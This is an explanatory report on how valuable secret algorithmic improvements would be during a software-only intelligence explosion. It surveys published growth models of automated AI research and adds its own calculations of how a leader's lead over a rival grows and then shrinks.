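# The value of secret algorithmic improvements in a software-only intelligence explosion

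## What a software-only intelligence explosion is, and how a secret's worth is measured

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, causing progress to speed up sharply. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly describe the speed-up as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less.

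In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems find better algorithms, training methods and data, and those gains alone accelerate AI progress while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, hold hardware constant as a simplifying assumption, though they expect that in reality it would keep improving. The assumption isolates the case that needs no new factories, so a company could go through the whole process in its existing data centres.

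Secrets are unusually important in a software-only intelligence explosion. If nobody's chip stock changes, software is the main thing a developer can improve relative to its rivals, and at first only the company that finds an improvement knows about it.

### The loop

A software-only intelligence explosion starts when a company trains an AI system that can do all of its researchers' work, from proposing ideas to writing code and running experiments, and so could replace them all. This is called full automation of AI research. The company runs many copies of the system on its chips, and the copies look for better software. Some improvements reduce the compute each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies. Others make training more productive, so the next model is a better researcher. The larger and more capable workforce then starts another round.

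Chan and colleagues estimate how big the first such workforce could be. They think OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. A software improvement that halved the compute needed to run each copy would turn 20 million into 40 million without any new chips.

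That headcount is generous in one respect, since it is calculated as if all of OpenAI's capacity for running models went to research and none to customers. It also depends on expert-level systems needing about as much computing power to run as today's systems. And it leaves out experiment compute, the computing power those researchers would need to test their ideas.

A workforce of that size would probably speed up research at once, but an explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, so each round of improvement has to make the next one come sooner. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the pace of progress might only hold steady, or even slow, as the workforce grows. Economists express the balance between these two effects as the returns to research effort.

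### Why software could go first

Better software is one of several ways in which AI could feed back into its own improvement. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguish three loops. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

| Loop | What AI does | Whose work it takes over | Main delay in each round |
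|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | Researchers at AI companies | Training a new model: about three months |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Researchers at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Adapting factories and printing new chips: many months |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, with the help of robots | Everyone who builds and runs chip factories | Building new factories: years |

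AI companies are well placed to automate software research before chip research or chip production. Software research is entirely digital, it happens in their own offices, and they can generate the training data for it themselves. Chip research is mostly desk work too, but much of the skill passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and new manufacturing ideas need physical trials. Automating chip production requires capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

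The software feedback loop would also be the fastest. A company that retrains its model every three months completes four cycles a year, and it can make some changes in days through post-training (adjustments to a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning). So even if AI took over chip and software research on the same day, the software loop would complete several cycles before the first improved chips were ready.

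Three months is still a delay, and Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the things that could hold an explosion back, though they report no direct evidence on how much. They agree with Forethought that software has the shortest feedback cycle, but this adds less support than agreement between independent papers would, because Davidson co-wrote both.

If the software feedback loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own, it might be strong enough when combined with the chip technology loop, and the chip production loop could add to both later. So slower kinds of intelligence explosion would still be possible even if a software-only one isn't.

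### Software, effective compute and secrets

Software, in this literature, covers everything that improves AI other than more or better chips. Eth and Davidson include the structure of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, techniques for obtaining good data, and prompting. They also include scaffolding, the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a long task. Many writers call improvement in all this "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that the name may mislead, because better data might account for most of the gains. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.)

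Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company doubles its chips and halves the computing power its methods need, its effective compute quadruples.

The efficiency half of that product grows through techniques called compute multipliers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of a 2x multiplier, which lets a developer spend $5 million instead of $10 million to train a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, many of them small (around 1.2x), some around 2x, and once in a while one around 10x. He adds that companies seldom keep the savings and instead spend as much as before, or more, to get a smarter model.

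A "10x secret" may be one breakthrough or many minor tricks. Thirteen techniques that each give a 1.2x improvement combine to slightly more than 10x if they do not interfere with each other.

A technique's multiplier can vary with the amount of computing power used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares an old method A with a new method A′ using a function f(C), defined so that A′ with computing power C/f(C) performs as well as A with computing power C. The multiplier is the value of f at a chosen C. Some techniques help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, so anyone who quotes a multiplier should state the scale at which it holds.

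The transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is a publicly known example. Nearly all large language models now use some form of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 103 transformer models with 127 models of other designs and estimated the transformer's multiplier at 7.2x, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. The paper also cites an earlier comparison on a translation benchmark, in which a transformer matched a 2014 design with 61 times less compute. The measured gain evidently depends a lot on the task and the rival method, even for a technique that anyone has been able to study for years.

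An algorithmic secret is a technique or piece of know-how with a compute multiplier above 1 that one developer uses and its rivals do not know. The transformer would have been one if Google had kept it to itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, examines how companies could protect such knowledge. It covers techniques for training a model, refining it afterwards and running it efficiently. Methods of cleaning data count, but datasets and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) do not.

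Excluding weights matters in practice because a thief who copies a model's weights can run that model immediately but gains only that model, whereas a stolen training technique can be applied to every later model the thief trains. Applying it takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues hold that the value of a stolen technique depends heavily on who receives it. This is especially true of techniques whose multipliers grow with compute, because a recipient with few chips gets a smaller multiplier.

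All these measures suit efficiency gains better than new abilities. When a new system does the same job with less computing power, the gain translates directly into a multiplier, but a new ability may not. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a conversation, and Eth and Davidson ask how anyone would quantify that improvement. A secret that provides a new ability can be valuable yet add little to measured effective compute.

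### From multipliers to months

Discussions of competition between developers usually put a lead in months, so multipliers need converting. Take a leader with a secret worth a multiplier m, and a rival that is its equal in everything else. Suppose the rival's effective compute grows by a factor g every year. After t months it has grown by g^(t/12), and the rival reaches the leader's present position when that quantity equals m. Solving for t gives

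months of lead = 12 × ln(multiplier) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the leader keeps improving at the same pace as the rival, the gap stays at that number of months for as long as the rival lacks the secret.

For a 10x secret the answer depends on which growth factor goes into the formula. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the recent gain from algorithms at roughly 3x a year. With that figure the secret is worth 12 × 2.30 / 1.10, or about 25 months. Forethought uses an Epoch estimate that effective compute as a whole has been growing 10x a year, and at that rate the same secret is worth exactly 12 months. The results for some other multipliers, including the transformer's, are as follows:

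| Compute multiplier | Months of lead if software efficiency grows 3x a year | Months of lead if effective compute grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 2 | 1 |
| 2x | 8 | 4 |
| 7.2x (the transformer) | 22 | 10 |
| 10x | 25 | 12 |

Ho and colleagues made the same conversion for the transformer. They estimated that algorithms had become about 20,000 times more efficient over nine years, or 3x a year, and concluded that the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Their confidence interval corresponds to a range of 13 to 42 months.

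The two columns differ because the rival catches up differently in each. In the first, the rival improves only its software, so the secret is worth 25 months of ordinary software progress. In the second, the rival also buys more chips, and needs 12 months to match the leader's current effective compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power behind frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Multiplying that by the 3x a year from algorithms gives 15x a year, which would shorten the wait to about 10 months. A rival that cannot get more chips, because of export controls or lack of money, would still need 25 months.

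Neither growth factor is certain. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that algorithmic gains were about 4x a year, which would make a 10x secret worth 20 months of software progress. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which lowers the figure to 15 months. A claim that a secret is "worth a year" therefore means little unless its author states what kind of progress the year measures and the assumed rate of that progress.

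The software column is the relevant one for a software-only intelligence explosion, since chip stocks are fixed by assumption. But the rate at the head of that column describes research by people with some help from AI, and in an explosion that rate would rise. If software progress ran ten times as fast, efficiency would triple about every five weeks, and a 10x secret would amount to a lead of two and a half months. A rival would still have to close the same 10x gap in effective compute. Leads stated in months therefore shrink as progress accelerates, so a comparison between a lead today and a lead during an explosion has to include both months and effective compute.

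The value of secret improvements in such a period depends on how fast and how far software can improve once AI systems do the research, and on how much of the gain a developer can keep from its rivals. Even if software improved enormously, every new technique could reach competitors within weeks. A developer can lose the benefit of a secret through a leak or theft, or because a rival discovers the same thing independently or finds something better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the time a secret stays valuable to vary widely, from a few weeks for some techniques to years for others.

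## Growth models of automated AI research

Several researchers have adapted economists' models of technological progress to the case where AI does the research that improves AI. Their results concern the speed of progress and matter only indirectly for the value of secrets, because a head start of a given length is worth more when progress is fast.

### When progress accelerates

Eth and Davidson explain the condition for acceleration with a toy example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easy ideas have been used, but there are now twice as many researchers to write them. It arrives faster than the first doubling if it takes fewer than four papers.

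| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress holds steady | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because the workforce exactly doubles. In the accelerating case, the waiting times add up to eight months, so in the model, software becomes infinitely good eight months after full automation. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress before then.

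The value r, called the returns to research effort, expresses the same condition as one number. It is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100 people. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. The rows of the table correspond to an r of about 0.6, 1 and 1.7.

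Progress could still be fast with r below 1, at least at first. Suppose full automation has cut software's doubling time to one month. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to the current yearly pace of frontier AI progress from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

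Eth and Davidson estimate r at 1 to 4 from the history of efficiency gains and researcher numbers, then lower it to 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed stock of chips. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put r at around 1 or slightly higher, and see about a 50% chance that software alone would keep progress accelerating if no human decision slowed it. They also add the r values of separate feedback loops, and see about a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops together would keep progress accelerating.

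### Chips for experiments and time for training

Eth and Davidson cut their estimate of r because past software progress happened while computing power was growing fast. Researchers could run more and larger experiments each year, and each increase in hardware scale opened up new techniques to discover. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would lose both advantages, and millions of automated researchers would each have very little compute for experiments.

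They see several ways round the limit on compute. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments of a given size. Automated researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate from them, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With so much labour available, they could catch design flaws before experiments start and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also shift towards scaffolding and fine-tuning, which need less compute.

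These replies are plausible, but Eth and Davidson don't estimate how much compute each would save. Extrapolation also looks least reliable for techniques whose multipliers grow with scale, because a small experiment would show little of their benefit.

Long training runs also limit how often the feedback loop can repeat. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for training a larger system. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

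That reply holds only while developers can keep shortening the feedback loop, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that modellers have neglected this. He calls the time taken by each cycle of the loop the generation time. If it is fixed, a year can contain only a limited number of generations, so progress can't approach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain from each generation. That kind of growth requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. Ord expects that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

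Ord also shows that technology can grow faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity. In the standard equation, the rate at which technology improves is proportional to its level, A, raised to some power. Any power above 1 gives a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. But if the rate is A × log A, technology outgrows every exponential and is still finite at every date. So acceleration alone would not be enough to tell which of these curves progress was following.

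### A simulation with a limit on software

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a limit into their simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They follow one AI company from the moment of full automation, hold its chips constant, and assume that it never pauses for safety checks or legal advice. Three equations describe its research:

rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

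R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software, R the total research input, L cognitive labour (the thinking the AI researchers do) and C experiment compute. The constants a, b, c and d fit the equations to the starting pace of progress.

In the top equation, research input raises the level of software. The exponent λ is below 1 because parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above 0 because improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

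The middle equation combines labour with experiment compute, and α is the weight on labour. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, to 1. At this value, extra labour can always make up for scarce experiment compute, though each addition helps less than the last. A lower value would make the fixed stock of chips a much tighter constraint.

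The bottom equation completes the feedback loop by making labour proportional to software. If the company's software becomes twice as good, the company has twice as much research labour.

Since C is constant, the equations make software's growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β). Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if r, the ratio λα/β, is greater than 1. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so r is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2.

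With only these equations, software efficiency would again grow to infinity for any r above 1. So Davidson and Houlden add an effective limit, a level of software efficiency beyond which no further gain is possible on given hardware. Every time software efficiency doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. They concede that this rule could easily be wrong in either direction, because returns might collapse far from the limit or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

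They then ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten):

| Input | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x to 32x | 8x | Surveys of AI researchers and an economic formula |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past research on image recognition, with adjustments |
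| Distance to the effective limit, in orders of magnitude | 6 to 16 | 11 | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses about what could surpass it |
| Returns to parallel labour, λα | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Assumptions about duplicated work and labour's share |

#### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden model full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies cognitive labour by 900, but progress speeds up much less, because parallel researchers duplicate work and experiment compute stays the same. Their economic formula gives a speed-up of 2.8x from the extra researchers and 5.5x from the faster thinking, or about 15x together.

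A survey of five AI researchers gave answers on either side of that figure. When asked directly how much faster AI progress would be, they gave a geometric mean of 5x, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 10x for software alone. When the researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, the equivalent figure was 28x. The scenario forecast *AI 2027* has figures from 5x to 417x, depending on how capable the AI systems doing the research are. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median, 8x, partly because weaker AI systems would have found the easiest improvements before full automation.

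#### The returns to research effort

For r, they begin with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| The estimate leaves out fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
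| Returns will have worsened by the time of full automation | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the initial one only because large upward and downward adjustments roughly cancel. Removing either upward adjustment would push the median below 1. The evidence for the larger one, a doubling for more capable models, consists of small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5. The claim that progress would probably accelerate therefore depends heavily on judgement. With r spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, about 58% of the simulations start with r above 1.

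### How much progress, and how quickly

| Progress at the recent rate | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here means the amount that chips and software together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of it, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. They estimate a probability of about 60% that three years of progress occurs within one year, and about 20% that ten years of progress does. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure of these estimates seriously.

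Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so six years of progress at that rate is a million-fold gain. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would then have 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Each system would surpass a top human expert in ability by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses a median one.

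If thinking four times as fast takes four times the compute, the extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000. The other factor of 250 would go toward making each system more capable. That part of the conversion is the most speculative, since nobody has observed AI researchers of that quality.

#### The median case by hand

In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so with an initial speed-up of 8x the first doubling takes 11.4 days. After each doubling, the time for the next is multiplied by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)), where p = λα = 0.3. When r is 1.2, the multiplier is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days.

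The limit is eleven orders of magnitude of training efficiency away, or about 36.5 doublings. Davidson and Houlden estimate that each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about two doublings of software, because the company gets a more capable model as well as a cheaper one. That puts the limit about 73 software doublings away, so r falls by 1.2/73, or about 0.016, with each software doubling.

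| Software doublings completed | Days since full automation | r | Days for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 11 | 1.18 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 22 | 1.17 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 33 | 1.15 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 63 | 1.10 | 9.6 |
| 12 | 119 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| 24 | 234 | 0.81 | 11.5 |

r falls to 1 after about six doublings of training efficiency, which are twelve doublings of software. By then training efficiency has improved by 1.8 orders of magnitude out of a possible 11. Progress stops accelerating a sixth of the way to the limit, and after about eight months it is back to its initial pace. A higher starting r would keep it accelerating for longer: with an r of 2.4, acceleration would last for 58% of the distance.

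In the median case, software progress accelerates much less after automation than I. J. Good's idea of machines that design ever better machines suggests. Software improves eight times as fast as before automation at the start, and about ten times as fast at its peak. It doubles about 33 times over the first year, compared with 32 times under a constant eightfold speed-up. Either way, the company gets about four years of AI progress in one year. The forecast of three years of progress in one year therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up, while the feedback loop matters more for the chance of ten years of progress in one.

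Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden contrast their own view with this, but their median case is closer to it than their headline suggests. In that case, progress accelerates for less than two orders of magnitude, although it remains fast well beyond that.

Training time is a problem for these figures. A full training run now takes about three months, so only one would fit into the four months in which software doubles twelve times. Most of the gains would have to come from shorter runs, post-training or more efficient ways of running existing models. Davidson and Houlden test a version of the simulation in which training has to get faster in step with software progress, and the chance of three years' progress in one barely changes (57% instead of 56%). But this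 version only tests whether retraining would hold back further acceleration, and on median inputs there is little acceleration to hold back. It doesn't test whether software could double every 11 days to begin with. That rate comes from the initial speed-up, which is based largely on researchers' guesses.

### How far away the limit is

Davidson and Houlden describe the distance to the effective limit as a massive remaining uncertainty. To estimate it, they compare a person's lifetime of learning, which takes roughly 10^24 computing operations, with the training of the first AI able to automate research, which they suppose takes 10^28. On these figures, training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They widen this estimate of four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six.

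Davidson and Houlden then list ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people do. The human brain may see far too little data for its size, and correcting this could improve efficiency by 10x to 100,000x. Better teaching material might add 3x to 300x, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints another 3x to 100x. Including the smaller items on the list, the low estimates multiply to 4 orders of magnitude and the high estimates to 14. They lowered the high total to 10 orders of magnitude because 14 seemed extreme and they may have counted some gains twice.

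Lukas Finnveden objected that this range is too narrow. He did not find the high end so extreme for an estimate of what arbitrarily advanced technology could achieve, since the cost of transistors improved by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas this part of the estimate starts from the human brain. But he accepted that the range could reasonably be wider and reran the simulation with the high end raised from 10 to 16.

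The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from around 15% to around 25%, and the chance of fifteen years' progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. This fits the hand calculation, in which the company makes three years of progress long before it nears the limit. A distant limit matters mainly if r starts high, because acceleration then continues for much longer.

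Some historical evidence supports caution. Epoch found that the training efficiency of models at the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, improved by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no gain much larger than this over any period. However, this measures how much less compute developers need to reproduce an old level of performance. The simulation requires an estimate of how much better a model they could train with the same compute, and there may be more room for that kind of improvement.

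The chance of ten years' progress in one year also depends on when the simulation starts. In another version, Davidson and Houlden let AI speed up research gradually over five years before full automation. Software then starts further from its limit and r starts higher, with a median of 1.7. The chance of ten years' progress rises to 32%, while the chance of three years' progress stays at about 60%.

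### When people still do some of the research

Davidson and Houlden treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this is wrong for research as a whole, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore distinguishes improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

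In Tadepalli's model AI never does all the research. As technology improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The tasks are also hard to substitute for one another, so a surplus of code can't fully make up for a shortage of good research questions. An intelligence explosion then requires both of these numbers to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

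capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

As in Davidson and Houlden's equations, λ reflects duplicated work and β the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of human-only tasks shrinks by μ%. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses α for the share of tasks that AI can do, whereas Davidson and Houlden use it for the weight on labour in research.

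Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so they are close to r in the other models. Capability returns are the number of times the most research the company could do with unlimited AI labour doubles for the same increase in effort. Tasks that only humans can do limit that maximum, so it rises as fewer of them remain.

If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI needs less and less compute for its own tasks, but the company still has to wait for its human researchers to finish theirs. If only capability improves fast enough, AI takes on more and more tasks, but the fixed stock of compute is spread more thinly across them. The slower kind of improvement therefore limits overall progress, however fast the other is.

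#### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Tadepalli estimates both numbers from recent trends. For efficiency, he combines four estimates to find that the compute needed for a given task has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at the leading laboratories have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since about late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, the rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07. He acknowledges that the ratio is mismatched, because the efficiency estimates cover different periods, one of them only April 2024 to November 2025.

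Tadepalli measures capability using time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45.

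He then varied all the inputs in 200,000 simulations.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The figure is also less comparable to Davidson and colleagues' 50% than it looks, because they asked what happens after full automation, while he assumes that full automation never comes. Because he includes no effective limit, an explosion in his model is acceleration that never stops, and he does not estimate how much progress it would bring in a year.

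His finding about which condition is harder to meet seems more robust. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and at the main estimate, cutting them by about 6% would prevent an explosion. Knowing the exact speed of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do.

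The four estimates used for this input vary widely. One, based on the falling price of running models at a fixed score on a science test, puts efficiency growth at 1.17 a year on the logarithmic scale. Another, from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, includes only improvements whose benefit does not depend on the scale of training, and puts it at 0.09. Using that figure alone would put efficiency returns at about 0.1 and rule out an explosion. The low figure deserves some weight because a company with a fixed stock of chips can't move to the larger scales at which many past improvements paid off. However, it applies to training, while Tadepalli's model depends on the cost of running AI researchers.

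In Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model (2026), as Tadepalli describes it, research ideas are apples on a tree and AI can pick all those up to a certain height. Better AI can reach higher, much as it takes over more tasks in Tadepalli's own model. But the apple-picking model simplifies by treating AI labour as abundant, so the number of pickers never limits progress. If Tadepalli is right that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, the model omits the most important constraint.

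### What the models leave out

Experiment compute may be the most important omission from Tadepalli's model, which uses all its compute to run AI researchers and none to test their ideas. He acknowledges that experiment compute could be one of the biggest bottlenecks, so meeting both of his conditions would not guarantee an explosion. The model also treats AI judgement that surpasses the best human researchers' as only an efficiency gain on tasks people can already do, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman skill at choosing what to research.

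Davidson and Houlden do model experiment compute, but not how AI would improve software. They assume that each doubling of effective compute continues to improve AI as much as it has in recent years. That might be too optimistic if a company has to spend much of its compute generating good training data, and too pessimistic if AI finds a fundamentally better approach. They also hold the company's number of chips constant, although in practice it would probably buy more.

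None of these models includes a second developer. In each, one company or one undivided field does all the research and uses every improvement, so the models don't cover how leaks might help a rival catch up. Ord comes closest, remarking in passing that faster progress would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

This omission may also affect the estimates of r. Epoch's figure of 1.4 for image recognition compares the whole field's progress with its number of researchers, and many teams in the field published their methods and built on each other's. A company in a secretive race would gain less from other people's ideas, so its returns could be lower than the historical figure, unless its automated workforce were so large that outside ideas hardly mattered.

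Still, the median case gives a rough sense of what a head start could be worth. Suppose a rival follows the same path one month behind and learns nothing from the leader. Before automation, when software doubles every three months, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as good as the rival's. At the fastest point of the median case, when software doubles every nine days, it is about 10 times as good. The gap would be smaller if the leader's techniques leaked during the month, but the models cannot represent how quickly they would leak.

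## What secrecy adds when a leader and a follower both automate research

Extending the growth models to a second developer takes simple arithmetic, but nobody appears to have published the calculation. Most of the numbers below are therefore original calculations and are labelled as such.

### A four-month head start

Suppose a leader fully automates its research and a follower with the same number of chips does so four months later. The follower learns nothing from the leader, so it makes the same progress four months late. If software efficiency grows at its ordinary pace of 3x a year, the leader's software is 3^(4/12), or about 1.4, times as efficient as the follower's. If automation makes progress eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, the leader's software is 3^(32/12), or about 19, times as efficient by the time the follower automates.

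If the leader shared every new improvement immediately, the gap would stay at 1.4x, and the follower would need only half a month to cover it at the new pace. In this original calculation, secrecy gives the leader a 19x lead instead of a 1.4x lead.

The same arithmetic gives much larger numbers with the growth rate that Davidson and Houlden use in their simulation:

| Measure of software progress (original calculations) | Four-month gap at the ordinary pace | Four-month gap at eight times that pace |
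|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, growing 3x a year | 1.4x | 19x |
| Davidson and Houlden's training efficiency, doubling every 6 months | 1.6x | 40x |
| Davidson and Houlden's software, doubling every 3 months | 2.5x | 1,600x |

Most of the difference comes from the units. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months because Epoch leaves out improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three months to convert from training efficiency to software, which they measure by the number of parallel AI researchers that would be equally useful.

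A 1,600x gap therefore means that the leader's better software is as useful as having 1,600 times as many AI researchers. The leader can train the same model with 40 times less compute, not 1,600 times less, so 40x is the figure to compare with 19x.

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

The follower in this example is always four months behind, so the gap depends on how much the leader achieved in the last four months. If r is above 1, the leader achieves more in each four-month period than in the one before, and the gap widens. If r is 1, the gap stays the same, and if r is below 1, it narrows even though the follower has learned nothing.

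When software doubles every month, a one-month lead is worth about 2x. Using Eth and Davidson's doubling times, this report calculates that four doublings later the same lead is worth about 10x if r is 3, but only about 1.2x if r is 0.7.

The effective limit eventually narrows the gap, whatever the initial value of r. The leader slows as it runs out of improvements to find, while the follower is still making the easier ones. The next table applies a four-month lag to Davidson and Houlden's median case, in which r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily. The figures are original calculations and refer to training efficiency.

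| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6x |
| 4 | about 70x |
| 6 | about 100x |
| 8 | about 75x |
| 12 | 16x |
| 16 | 5x |
| 20 | 3x |

The leader's advantage peaks after about six months and falls to a sixth of its peak by the end of the year. Perfect secrecy would not have stopped this decline, because the follower eventually finds every improvement for itself. The value of the lead would then depend on what the leader could do during the months when its advantage is large. A higher r or a more distant limit would make the advantage larger and longer-lasting.

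### A follower with a tenth of the chips

Now suppose the follower has all of the leader's software but only a tenth of its compute. It can run a tenth as many AI researchers, and each has as much compute for experiments as one of the leader's. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, the follower's total research input is then a tenth of the leader's, and the pace of progress is proportional to research input raised to the power λ. The follower's software therefore improves (1/10)^λ times as fast as the leader's.

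Duplicated work lowers λ, so it reduces the benefit of the leader's extra chips. With λ at 0.5, the follower progresses at about 32% of the leader's pace. Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.6 gives about 25%, and with no duplication it would be 10%. These percentages are original calculations, but they don't depend on how easily labour can replace experiment compute, since the follower has a tenth of the leader's supply of each.

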